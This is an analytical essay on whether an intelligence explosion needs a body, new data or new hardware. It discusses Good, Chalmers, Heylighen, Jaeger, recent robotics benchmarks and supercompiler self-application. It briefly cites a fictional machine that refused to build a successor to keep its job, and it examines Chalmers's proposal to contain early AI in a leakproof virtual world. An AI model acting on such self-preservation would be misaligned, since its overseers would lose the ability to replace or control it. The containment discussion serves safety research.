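# Whether an intelligence explosion can happen by computation alone: embodiment and closed-world objections

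## The argument for an intelligence explosion and what a closed world is

An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in machine intelligence far beyond the human level, in which each generation of systems designs a better one. Much of the debate concerns whether the process would start and whether people could control it. A narrower dispute is whether computation alone could sustain it. Designing a machine is a kind of thinking, so if thinking is computation, enough computation may seem sufficient. Critics reply that intelligence also depends on a body, an environment, fresh data or experiments, so a computer cut off from these could not get far past the human level. However, neither of the two best-known versions of the original argument requires the machine to be cut off from anything.

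### Good's machine

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

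The machine Good described had senses, a way to act, a teacher and a supply of hardware, so he did not assume that a sufficiently clever machine would need only time to think. He had in mind a vast artificial neural network joined to a "sensorium and motorium", his words for its input and output. It would learn from experience through positive and negative reinforcement, and teaching it would resemble teaching a child. He also considered a machine from a science fiction story that refused to design a better one for fear of losing its job, and answered that such a machine could still improve itself out of all recognition "by acquiring new equipment".

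### Chalmers's premises and defeaters

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's paragraph into an argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which step fails. ("Singularity" is his word for an intelligence explosion of Good's kind.) He uses three labels. AI is machine intelligence at least equal to an average human's. AI+ exceeds the most intelligent human. AI++ is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The premises then run:

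1. AI will arrive before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that AI++ will arrive before too long. Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so "before too long" also means within centuries. He deliberately kept these dates loose. Good had expected an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. Chalmers, writing in 2010, said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

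Chalmers gives two arguments for premise 1. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to emulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it faster. Premise 2 relies on what he calls extendible methods, which people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning is an extendible method, but brain emulation is not obviously one, since a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Premise 3 rests on the proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If the thesis is true, every machine in a chain could design a successor significantly more intelligent than itself, until the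 chain reached AI++.

Each premise and the conclusion include the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems. Chalmers (2012), in *The Singularity: A Reply*, divides defeaters into situational ones, such as catastrophes and resource shortages, and motivational ones, such as a decision not to build a successor. The definition is narrower than "whatever prevents an explosion" because that broader definition would make the conclusion trivially true.

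None of the three premises involves isolation, and Chalmers even allows that the AI need not be a computational system. The idea of a closed world comes instead from an argument about speed and a proposal about safety.

### The speed explosion

A speed explosion is a rapid rise in how fast minds run, with no change required in what they can work out. Ray Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, started from the falling price of computing, which he took to halve every four years, and asked what would happen once artificial computer scientists joined the human ones in bringing it down. When the artificial community grew as large as the human one, he reasoned, the halving time would itself halve, to two years. His model has two equations:

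dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here c is the size of the research community, human and artificial together, with the human community alone counting as 1; x is the computing power that a dollar buys, which starts at 1; and R is the rate of spending on artificial researchers. The first equation says that spending adds researchers at the current price, and the second says that the price falls faster when there are more researchers. The constant A, about 0.173, makes the price halve every four years, the ordinary rate, if c stays at 1. Since an increase in either c or x makes the other grow faster, the community reaches infinite size in a finite time for any positive R. If a year's spending would buy a tenth of the human community's capacity at starting prices, this takes about 11 years.

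Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that such results usually indicate that the equations break down near that point, and he estimated growth of at least a hundredfold over the 11 years instead. He also noted that the result depends most on the assumption that cost will keep falling exponentially, which had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits.

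Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996) put the argument in a few lines in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to an internet mailing list. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of researchers' work. Once the researchers are programs running on the newest computers, each doubling halves the calendar time needed for the next. The first doubling takes two years, the second one year, the third six months, and so on, and the whole series adds up to four years. Yudkowsky wrote that no "enhanced smartness" is necessary. The economist Robin Hanson (1996) replied the next day that "Computer power does not equal smartness." Yudkowsky has since declared everything he produced up to 2002 obsolete, but the halving series is still the clearest statement of the idea, and Chalmers quotes a version of it.

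Chalmers calls the speed explosion and the intelligence explosion logically independent because he treats speed and intelligence as separate quantities. A mind that runs a thousand times faster reaches the same conclusions sooner, but not necessarily better ones. Conversely, each designer in a series could be more intelligent than the last but take just as long to produce a successor, so intelligence would rise with no gain in speed. The two explosions work well together, though. Chalmers imagines a machine that needs two years of its own subjective time to produce a successor twice as fast and 10% more intelligent. If this could go on indefinitely, infinitely many generations would appear within four calendar years. He grants that the laws of physics rule that out, but sees little reason to think that human minds are near the physical limits.

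His figures imply that after ten rounds the machines would be about a thousand times as fast as at the start and about 2.6 times as intelligent. The tenth round would last roughly a day and a half, and in that time somebody would have to design, manufacture and install new processors. He counts the designers' thinking time and treats everything else as if it sped up at the same rate. This is already a closed world of a sort, because the outside world supplies the chips without adding any delay.

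### A virtual world as a safety measure

The other route leads to real isolation. Chalmers asked how people could check that a new AI was benign before giving it free access to their surroundings. An AI with a robot body would share the physical environment with people, might compete with them for space and energy, and could physically harm them. He therefore proposed that researchers create early AI and AI+ in virtual worlds, or simulated environments, and study the systems under many conditions. In the ideal case, which he named the "leakproof singularity", nothing gets out of the simulation, and each generation might design the next within it, all the way to AI++.

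He thought perfect isolation was unattainable, because people who observe a virtual world take information out of it. He also thought it would be pointless, because a system that affected nobody would be useless. He still recommended approximating it in the early stages, which included letting in as little information as possible, with no direct communication and no access to information about human beings. This precaution would withhold from the system much of what the critics think intelligence depends on.

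Chalmers himself noted a drawback. The host computer limits how fast and capable the inhabitants of a virtual world can be, and so limits any self-amplification inside it. Simulating something like an entire physical world would take an enormous amount of processing. A world with a simple physics, in which the inhabitants' minds ran as separate programs, would need less. But inhabitants who investigated such a world would never find their own "brains", and they could improve themselves only if somebody gave them special access to their own code. He concluded that an explosion within a virtual world may be limited, at least while human computing power is. This did not trouble him much, because researchers could then examine early systems without worrying about an explosion. If they liked what they found, they could open the world in stages, first to limited communication and later to physical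 bodies.

The best-known academic defender of the intelligence explosion had accepted part of the closed-world objection before his critics responded, and he planned to keep the world closed only temporarily.

### The 2012 symposium

The *Journal of Consciousness Studies* published Chalmers's paper and followed it in 2012 with a symposium of 26 commentaries. By Chalmers's count, about four thought an explosion likely and about seven were wholeheartedly sceptical. Francis Heylighen, who works in cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), was one of the sceptics. His *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012) argued that intelligence cannot arise in a closed system. Marcus Hutter, an AI researcher at the Australian National University and ETH Zürich, was one of the supporters, but his *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) found an explosion implausible in a virtual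 world with a fixed amount of computing power. In *papers on AI and computation*, an annotated list of his own work, Chalmers still thinks the argument "holds up pretty well".

### Four kinds of closure

Heylighen and Hutter describe different closed worlds. Heylighen's brain in a vat has no senses or limbs for dealing with the world. The inhabitants of Hutter's virtual society have simulated bodies, simulated surroundings and one another, but they cannot get a bigger computer. "Closed" can mean that a system lacks any one of four things, and an argument that applies to one of these cases may not apply to the others.

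A system may have no body. A chatbot, for example, has no limbs or sense organs, but it exchanges messages with people all day and can receive any amount of new text.

An AI system may have no live interaction with an environment, so it never gets to act and see what follows. For example, a program might receive new telescope images every night but cannot control where the telescope points.

An AI system may get no new data of any sort from outside the computer. A chess program that starts with the rules and improves by playing against itself is an example. It makes moves and receives their results, but everything happens on a simulated board.

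A closed world can also mean one with no new hardware. For example, an AI developer might be unable to buy more chips. Its systems could still read the whole internet and operate robots in a laboratory, and the developer could keep improving its algorithms, but its total computing power would stay fixed.

Chalmers's sealed virtual world combines several of these. Its inhabitants may have simulated bodies and plenty of simulated interaction, but they receive almost nothing from outside, and their hardware grows only if the people running the simulation add more. Whether a simulated body counts as a body is disputed.

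| Objection | What the system must lack for the objection to apply |
|---|---|
| Intelligence requires a body that senses and acts | A body, and live interaction through it |
| A system fed only on its own output gains no information, so its improvement levels off | New data of any sort |
| Watching alone does not settle what causes what | Live interaction |
| Physical experiments take time that faster thinking cannot shorten | Live interaction quick enough to keep up with its thinking |
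| Intelligence cannot explode on a fixed amount of computing power | New hardware |
| AI research needs ever more computing power for experiments | New hardware |

These objections also challenge different parts of Chalmers's argument. If no machine without a body can be intelligent, premise 1 fails for machines without bodies but stands for robots. If self-improvement levels off without new data, the proportionality thesis is false for systems that receive none, and premise 3 fails for them. Chalmers counts resource shortages among the defeaters. If a shortage of chips is a defeater, his conclusion survives it, because the conclusion concerns only what happens when there are no defeaters. But he admits that it can be unclear whether a circumstance keeps a system from using a capacity or means the system never had it, and that resource limits might count as either. He says this will not matter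 much for his purposes. It matters for the hardware objections, because a machine that has worked out a better successor but has no hardware to run it on is exactly such a borderline case.

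## Whether intelligence needs a body and a life in the world

The broadest of these objections is that a machine with no body and nothing to act on would never become intelligent, so it could not start an intelligence explosion. Heylighen made this objection in a 2012 reply to Chalmers. His title refers to a brain in a vat, a philosophers' thought experiment about a living brain in a tank with no link to the outside. He thought an AI inside a sealed virtual world would be in much the same position.

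### Heylighen's argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Brains evolved to control action. Animals have them in order to find food, escape predators and get around, and abstract thought is a late addition.
2. Intelligence is therefore a continuing adaptation to circumstances. An animal acts, senses the result and corrects itself, over and over, through a great many sensory and motor channels at once. This is high-bandwidth feedback.
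3. A system with no sensors, no effectors (hands, wheels or anything else to act with) and no world to act in gets no such feedback.
4. Such a system can therefore be at best an expert system, a program that applies a stock of human knowledge to a fixed range of problems.

The second step concerns feedback from the world. Someone carrying a full cup of coffee across a room watches the surface of the coffee and adjusts, correcting small errors before they become large, rather than planning every muscle movement in advance. A program that only reasons from stored facts gets no such feedback, so if one of the facts is wrong, the error may never be detected.

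Heylighen drew on situated and embodied cognition, a school of thought that rejected the view of the mind as a program that manipulates symbols. In *The Embodied Mind* (1991), Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch argued that an organism brings forth a world that matters to it through its own bodily activity, rather than copying a ready-made world into its head. Luc Steels and Rodney Brooks, who edited *The Artificial Life Route to Artificial Intelligence* (1995), wanted to reach intelligence from the bottom up, starting with simple robots that respond directly to their surroundings. In *Being There* (1997), Andy Clark described how people use the body and the environment to do part of their thinking, as when they multiply long numbers on paper. George Lakoff and Mark Johnson held in *Philosophy in the Flesh* (1999) that even abstract concepts grow out of bodily experience through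 metaphor, which is why people speak of "grasping" an idea.

Heylighen also argued that engineered bodies were a harder bottleneck than computing power, because no machine had anything like an animal's sensors and muscles, and cheaper chips would not change that.

He also argued that an agent needs values, meaning whatever makes one thing matter more to it than another, to decide which problems to work on and what to notice. Calculation alone does not settle this. People get their values from evolution, culture and experience, and a program isolated from the world has none of these. Without values, he thought, self-improvement would slow down and level off. His separate argument about closed systems leads to the same conclusion.

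The weak point is the move from the first step to the second, because what an organ evolved to do does not determine what it needs in order to work. Hands can play the piano, though they did not evolve for it. Similarly, a brain that evolved to steer a body might do mathematics without steering anything at the time, and a machine might do mathematics without ever having steered anything. Heylighen's argument also needs the claim that thinking still depends on the body, which can mean several different things.

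### What "needs a body" can mean

The embodiment thesis, the claim that intelligence depends on having a body that senses and acts in an environment, has at least three readings. The strongest is that a body is part of what intelligence is. Intelligence would then be a skilled activity that stops without a body, as swimming stops without water. A weaker reading is that a mind can acquire intelligence only through its own body, though it might keep what it has learned after losing that body. The weakest is that a mind's history must include embodied experience, which may be someone else's.

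Three cases separate them.

| Reading | Person paralysed later in life | Brain in a vat with memories | Language model trained on human text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A body is part of what intelligence is | Intelligent only if sensing, or being alive, is enough | Not intelligent | Not intelligent |
| A mind acquires intelligence only through its own body | Can be intelligent | Can be intelligent if the memories are its own | Not intelligent |
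| Somebody's embodied experience is in its history | Can be intelligent | Can be intelligent | Can be intelligent |

Stephen Hawking kept doing physics for decades after motor neurone disease had almost completely paralysed him. So intelligence does not require much movement, at least in someone who could once move freely. But Hawking could still see and hear, he talked with colleagues, and he had a living body to maintain, so his case does not show that intelligence is possible without those things.

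The vat case is a stronger objection to the view that a body is part of intelligence. Suppose that surgeons removed a chess player's brain and kept it alive with no input at all. On this view, her intelligence would end when they cut the last nerve, even if she was halfway through working out a position in her head. Heylighen could reasonably answer that she would soon deteriorate. That may well be true, but it would show only that her brain needs input to keep working. Now suppose that her memories had been copied into a brain that never had a body. By hypothesis, that brain would finish the same calculation, and it is hard to see why its different past should make the result less intelligent. Learning through one's own body therefore seems to be the usual way to become intelligent, but not the only way.

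A language model is the real-life version of that second brain. It learns by predicting the next word in a vast amount of text, and it has never touched anything the text describes, but the people who wrote the text had bodies. Some had burned a finger and wrote that a pan stays hot after the stove is off, and others described their experiments, quarrels and illnesses. The model picks up some of what they learned without having had the experience. If language models are intelligent at all, only the weakest reading of the thesis can be true, and that reading is no obstacle to Chalmers's first premise, because the text already records the experience. It is still an open question how far a machine could get beyond the people whose writing it learned from.

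But an AI that developed in the sealed virtual world would lack most of this inheritance, because Chalmers bans information about human beings there. It would have to rely on whatever experience the simulation offered.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers answered Heylighen together with two other sceptics from the symposium, Susan Greenfield and Chris Nunn. All three had suggested that intelligence is more than information processing and that AI would leave out something crucial: understanding for Greenfield, embodiment for Heylighen and culture for Nunn.

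He replied that nothing in his argument equates intelligence with information processing. Even if intelligence is understanding, brain emulation and the example of evolution are still reasons to expect machines with human-level understanding. Extendible methods are a reason to expect machines that understand more than humans do, and those machines could create successors that understand more again.

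Chalmers replied that if bodies and culture are crucial, "AI can simply build them in." The argument for an intelligence explosion also applies to a robot that lives among other intelligent systems. Alternatively, programmers could emulate a brain along with its physical and cultural surroundings, which would take more computing than emulating the brain alone but would change nothing else. Chalmers called Heylighen's worry about values intriguing, but noted that Heylighen's only reason for it was that values need a rich environment, so the worry does not apply to an AI that has one.

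Elsewhere in the reply he estimated how long all this would take, though he admitted that his figures were rough guesses. He expected people to be able to simulate the brain's cells and connections very well by the end of this century, and he allowed another century for any remaining detail. He then wrote, "Throw in another century for embodiment and environmental interactions".

The first premise allows centuries, so it can absorb a century's delay, but the later two allow only decades. If every generation of machines needed new bodies and an upbringing in the world, the generations could not come faster than the upbringing, and Chalmers does not say how long that would take. His alternative, a simulated upbringing, might run faster, but it would need the enormous processing power he had warned about. The better answer, which he does not give here, is that machines can copy what they have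 learned. What one robot learned during its upbringing could be copied to a million others, and a successor could start with its predecessor's memories instead of starting as an infant.

Heylighen attacked the idea of an AI growing up in isolation, which Chalmers had proposed as a safety measure and never used as a premise in his argument. So Chalmers was right to complain that Heylighen expressed his scepticism "without really engaging these arguments". Heylighen did expect superhuman intelligence to arise, but from a network of people and machines that he called the Global Brain.

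The objection is much stronger against the safety measure of isolating an AI. If minds need a rich world to develop in, an AI raised in isolation would be stunted. It might be safe to study, but the researchers would learn little about how the same design would behave with a body and access to a library.

### Heylighen's evidence, then and now

In 2012 the record of AI research was on Heylighen's side. Cyc, which Douglas Lenat had started in 1984 in order to write down common sense as a huge collection of logical statements, had not become generally intelligent. IBM's Watson had beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, but it answered questions and did little else. Robots did have bodies, and they had reached about the level of insects. (Chalmers had defended the possibility of an intelligence explosion against this background for years. In 1996 he debated it on Australian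 television with both Lenat and Brooks.)

All this fits the embodiment thesis, which holds that knowledge without a body yields only expert systems and that bodies improve slowly from the bottom up. But later events favour a more mundane explanation that also fits, which is that in 2012 nobody had a good way to make machines learn from very large amounts of data.

Language models are not expert systems in Heylighen's sense, because nobody fixes the range of problems in advance. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first at carrying out scientific research workflows on a computer and second to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on hard physics reasoning. Both models also write software and hold conversations. A note in the MIT essay *Robot-Use Agents* describes current systems as descendants of language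 models that now work with more than text. Inputs such as pictures are still records of the world that somebody else made, so they do not give the models a body.

Giving such a model a body is a more direct test. In Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), language models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. They attempted ten household and light industrial tasks, such as playing a given melody on a toy piano, carrying a box to a shelf and putting laundry into a washing machine. For each task, a model had five practice episodes, from which it could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It was then scored on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, including every episode of the piano, abacus and conveyor belt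 tasks. Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded in 43.

The practice did not retrain the models. Apart from their notes on five short episodes, all their knowledge of tables, melodies and falling objects came from before they had the body. This is difficult to reconcile with the view that general intelligence has to develop from a mind's own sensing and acting.

The failures are just as unevenly spread across tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode without moving a package, but 90 attempts at loading the dishwasher put only five dishes in the rack, and no model finished with any laundry in the machine. People rely on touch to handle cloth and dishes, and a written description of how to do it helps only a little.

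Tests on real robots give similar results. The robotics company XDOF had language models operate two-armed robots on 16 tasks, with 30 trials of each, while human annotators recorded failed grasps and collisions. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra succeeded 19.6% of the time and GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, 41.2%. The newer model tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had managed in 143 earlier attempts. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) describes an OpenAI employee who gave GPT-6 Astra a cheap robot arm and some brushes and got a good painting of the Golden Gate Bridge on the fifth try. This was only one enthusiast's demonstration, but nobody would have expected an expert system to do it.

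General language models now hold the first two places in the index of robot-control benchmarks behind Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), ahead of every dedicated robot model. On the five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the best system succeeds in at least four out of five attempts on 43% of the tasks, up from 25% three months earlier and 17% a year before that. Playground adds that robots remain slow and that most tasks on real robots are still unsolved.

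Greengard's *Can LLMs Make Robots Smarter?* quotes Brooks, whose work Heylighen relied on, as saying that "Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way." This has not held up as a general statement, but it is partly right, because language models get help with the lowest level of control. Anthropic found that they mostly fail when they have to drive a robot's joints themselves, but can complete real navigation and manipulation tasks when they supervise an already trained controller. Such controllers commonly learn by trial and error, often in a simulator. Balance and gait may therefore need practice with a body, real or simulated, even if knowing what to do in a kitchen does not. Heylighen's argument would then hold for motor skill but not for general intelligence, which he meant it to cover.

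### Whether bodies are the harder bottleneck

If Heylighen's hardware argument is right, robots will stay clumsy until engineers can match the sensors and muscles of animals, and a better model on the same machine will bring little improvement. But the success rate on XDOF's benchmark doubled in two months with a new model, while the benchmark stayed the same. Software was evidently responsible for much of what had looked like a limit of robots' bodies.

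In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, an expert on robot tests acknowledges making the same mistake. His challenges included some that he thought would require a sense of force, such as inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. Robots with simple grippers and only cameras for sensors did them, given enough video demonstrations. People record these demonstrations by operating the robot by remote control, hundreds of times for one task. The robots therefore also draw on human bodily experience, in this case as recorded movements.

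In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) announced Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a Chinese news report on the release, DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 real tasks and found success rates 30% to 100% higher than before, depending on the type of task. At Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the production line needed, with 96% success. DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran or how fast the robot worked, so the figure is hard to compare with a human worker's.

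The new model succeeded at some tasks that the earlier model always failed. Another Chinese report, 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives success rates of 93% for closing a toolbox lid and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan, both up from zero. The rate for taking down a hanging mug rose from 29% to 75%.

Robots still struggle with fine hand movements. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* reports July 2026 results in which a robot with human-like hands succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 40% of attempts with a ziplock bag. Heylighen thought machines lacked the equipment for tasks like lining up a screw thread by feel, and he may yet be right. But a machine can design chips or write a learning algorithm without this dexterity, so his argument would rule out an intelligence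 explosion only if the dexterity mattered for designing AI.

### Having a body is not enough

People who now defend the strongest version of the thesis agree with Chalmers that engineers can give an AI a body, but they deny that this would make it embodied, so they would not count any of these robots as embodied.

In *Glamour muscles*, Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023) concede to critics of embodiment that moving through space is one kind of action among others, and they see no reason in principle why it should be more informative than using language. A robot that chooses what to look at may learn faster than a program with a fixed dataset, but that is only a gain in efficiency. They argue that living things are different because an organism continually takes part in making, repairing and changing its own body, and can fail at this and die. A phone that runs out of power works just as well after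 being recharged the next day, so survival doesn't shape what it does.

Beaulieu and Kriegman also want machines that can develop senses nobody planned. Their example is the cybernetician Gordon Pask, who grew metal circuits in a chemical solution and supplied more energy to those that responded to sound. The circuits became sensitive to vibration although nobody had designed a part for hearing. An image classifier will never become sensitive to temperature unless an engineer adds a thermometer, even if knowing the temperature would help it classify images. Beaulieu and Kriegman conclude that a program that cannot move might, under the right conditions, be more embodied than a walking, talking robot.

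This is a problem for Heylighen as well as for Chalmers, because Heylighen objected that the AI lacked sensors and effectors. It may even help the case for an explosion. Beaulieu and Kriegman wrote that no existing language model would ever commit itself to anything but language without expert modification. Language models still produce strings of symbols, but some of those strings are now programs that move a robot's arms. A machine that designs its successor can also include a thermometer in the design, much as Good's machine could improve itself by acquiring new equipment. Beaulieu and Kriegman object that when a program alters itself, its designers have already decided what it may alter. That is a fair description of the machines of 2023, but it fits less well with a chain of machines in which each designs the next from scratch.

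Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, gives a deeper reason for thinking that robots do not help. He holds that, besides reasoning, problem solving and learning, general intelligence requires common sense and the ability to set one's own goals, cope with ambiguous situations and find new ways to represent a problem. He argues that algorithms lack these further abilities because they are not agents, and that they differ from living agents in three respects.

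Organisms make themselves, a process biologists call autopoiesis. A cell's metabolism produces proteins, the proteins fold into working shapes only in the cell's regulated interior, and the membrane that regulates this interior is made of the cell's own products. A cell that stops making itself dies, so it has a goal that nobody gave it, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from somebody else.

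Organisms have no separate hardware and software. The genome codes for the enzymes that read it, and those enzymes work because they fold, a physical process that no gene specifies. Computer engineers, by contrast, keep programs as independent of the machine as they can. Putting a program into a robot does not remove this separation, because engineers still supply the rules by which sensors turn the world into code and motors turn code into movement.

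Finally, organisms live in what Jaeger, following the statistician Leonard Savage, calls a large world, where information is scarce and misleading and most problems are poorly defined. An algorithm works with well-defined data, in a small world. Solving a problem in a large world requires first working out which features are relevant, but that is itself a problem with its own relevant features, and so on without end. Nothing is relevant to an algorithm, because it cannot want or need anything. A bacterium escapes the regress because it has to stay alive, and evolution has equipped it to tell food from poison.

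Jaeger therefore put the chance that a language model would ever achieve real agency at almost zero, and predicted that general AI, if anyone creates it, will come from a biological laboratory. Neither Chalmers's offer to build in a body and a culture nor an emulated brain answers Jaeger's objection. He accepts that a program could imitate self-manufacture, but thinks the imitation would always leave out part of what an organism can do.

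The argument combines a claim about what agents are with a prediction about what algorithms can do, and the claim is the safer of the two. If agency means keeping oneself alive, no language model is an agent. The prediction was that algorithms could not compete with people at tasks that are poorly defined or call for common sense. Jaeger might say that a robotics benchmark is still a small world because it has a stated goal and a scoring rule. Even so, GPT-6.2 Astra had to work out from camera images of an unfamiliar room which things mattered for the job, and it usually did, which involves a good deal of picking out what is relevant even if it is mimicry.

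An intelligence explosion needs machines that design better machines, which may not require agency in Jaeger's sense. Even if an algorithm's goals always come from outside, a developer can give it the goal of designing a better AI. Jaeger himself says that algorithms are better than people at some tasks, including intricate mathematical proofs.

The same goes for values. Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, agrees with Heylighen that values belong to organisms, which have the values they do because natural selection eliminated creatures with different ones. He regards embodiment as a history of relations with an environment, so he does not count a robot as embodied. He concludes that an AI that does not maintain itself can express only its programmers' priorities. That could be enough for Chalmers's purposes, because a machine can still use priorities it got from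 people to choose between problems, and human text contains many judgements about what matters.

Goals borrowed from people are enough as long as someone can say in advance what would count as an improvement, such as a faster chip or a program with fewer errors. But later steps towards AI++ might depend on recognising that everyone had been asking the wrong question. If so, and if Jaeger is right that algorithms cannot do this for themselves, people would have to do it, and each such step would take as long as they needed.

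## Whether self-improvement without outside input must level off

Heylighen's second argument would apply even to a machine with values and a simulated body. He argued that any system that gets no outside input and keeps operating on itself ends in an attractor, so the gains from successive rounds of self-improvement shrink to nothing. Chalmers did not answer this argument in his reply.

An attractor is a region of a system's possible states that the system can enter but not leave. A marble rolling in a bowl comes to rest at the bottom, which is its attractor. The simplest attractor is a fixed point, a single state that the system's rule leaves unchanged. Heylighen's example is taking square roots repeatedly. Starting from 100, the results are 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33 and so on, approaching 1. The square root of 1 is 1, so 1 is a fixed point.

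His other example, which is closer to AI, is a supercompiler, a program that rewrites programs to make them run faster. Since it is itself a program, it can in principle rewrite itself. Heylighen imagined that the first rewriting makes it 2 times faster, the second 1.3 times and the third 1.1 times. After three rounds it runs about 2.9 times as fast as at the start. If each later gain were a third of the one before, the total speedup would never get much past 3 times.

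### What a supercompiler can do to itself

The computer scientist Valentin Turchin described the method in *The Concept of a Supercompiler* (1986). A supercompiler runs a program with some or all of its inputs left unknown and builds a map of the states the program can pass through. The map could grow forever, so when a new state is too similar to an earlier one, the supercompiler replaces both with a more general state that covers them. Once the map is finite, it writes a new program from the map and discards the old one. In one of Turchin's examples, the original program checked whether adding a number to 11011110 gives 100010100 in binary. The supercompiler solved this equation by turning the program into one that checks whether the number is 110110.

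Heylighen's description is correct but incomplete, and his figures cannot be measurements from this paper, because Turchin wrote that his supercompiler was "too big and too slow to be applied to itself as a whole". He compared the difficulty to building an aeroplane, where a more powerful engine also weighs more. Similarly, a cleverer supercompiler is a bigger program, so it is harder to supercompile. Turchin did measure a speed-up of about 40 times on two small programs written in other languages. Before supercompilation, these programs had to be run by an interpreter (a program that carries out another program's instructions one at a time), and most of the gain came from removing the interpreter's extra work. A supercompiler can remove that work only once, which supports Heylighen's view that later rounds find less to remove.

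*The Structure of a Self-Applicable Partial Evaluator* (Sestoft, 1985) describes Mix, a simpler relative of the supercompiler that did succeed in processing itself. Mix takes a program and part of its input and produces a faster version specialised for that input. When Mix specialises itself for an interpreter, it produces a compiler, which translates whole programs into faster code. When Mix specialises itself for Mix, it produces a compiler generator, which turns any interpreter into a compiler. Giving Mix to the compiler generator only produces the compiler generator again. Here self-application quickly reaches a fixed point, after producing two useful tools.

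However, a supercompiler is a poor model of Good's machine. It makes a program run faster without changing what the program computes. A supercompiler that has rewritten itself a hundred times therefore makes the same improvements to other programs as the original did, only faster. A machine that designs its successor is not restricted in this way, because the successor is meant to do what its designer could not.

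People made supercompilers more capable by changing how the programs worked. Turchin later extended the method with what he called metasystem transitions, in which one program examines, controls and manipulates another. Other researchers stacked supercompilers so that a higher one could use a lower one to prove facts about parts of a program, which allowed simplifications that a single supercompiler would miss. These arrangements are not examples of a closed system improving itself, because people thought of them, but they required a new idea about programs rather than new data about the world.

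### Whether the gains have to shrink

Repeating a rule leads to a fixed point only for some rules. Squaring undoes the square root, and from 100 it runs away:

| Rule | First results, starting from 100 | Where it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Take the square root | 10, 3.16, 1.78 | 1 |
| Square | 10,000, then 100 million | No limit |
| Add 1 | 101, 102, 103 | No limit |
| Gain 10%, then 5%, then 2.5%, and so on | 110, 115.5, 118.4 | About 121 |
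| Add 1, then 1/2, then 1/3, and so on | 101, 101.5, 101.83 | No limit |

All five rules are equally closed, because each uses only the previous result and, in the last two, the number of the round. So closure alone cannot explain why the square roots settle. Heylighen needs a reason to think that self-improvement resembles taking square roots more than squaring, and choosing the square root as the example does not provide one.

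Gains that shrink each round can still add up without limit, depending on how fast they shrink. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, they compound to only about 21% in all. Gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on eventually add up to more than any given number, but this is hardly an explosion, since the total takes 12,367 rounds to reach 10. Whether gains are shrinking also depends on how they are measured. Adding 1 each round is a constant gain in absolute terms, but the percentage gain shrinks towards zero.

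Drew McDermott, another sceptic in the symposium, objected that a series of exponentially smaller increases in intelligence reaches a limit. Chalmers replied that he had defined each generation as more intelligent than the last by at least a fixed amount. He said a sceptic therefore has to deny that machines can keep producing such generations, which means denying the proportionality thesis.

### Fixed rules and finite memory

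All this also applies to a program that rewrites its own code, because the processor it runs on follows the same instructions throughout. In *Principles of the self-organizing system*, the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby (1962) argued that, strictly speaking, no machine can change its own rule, because something else has to act on the machine. His own invention, the homeostat, kept its balance by rewiring itself when disturbed. Jeffrey Goldstein, who introduced a reprint of the paper, points out that an upper level of the device randomly rewired a lower level. If both levels count as one machine, that machine's rule never changed.

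Finite memory gives Heylighen a better argument than the square roots do. A computer with N bits of memory has 2^N possible states. If it is deterministic and gets no input, each state determines the next, so once a state recurs, everything after it recurs too. A state must recur within 2^N steps. A real computer that gets no new data or hardware must therefore eventually repeat the same cycle of states, whatever programs it runs.

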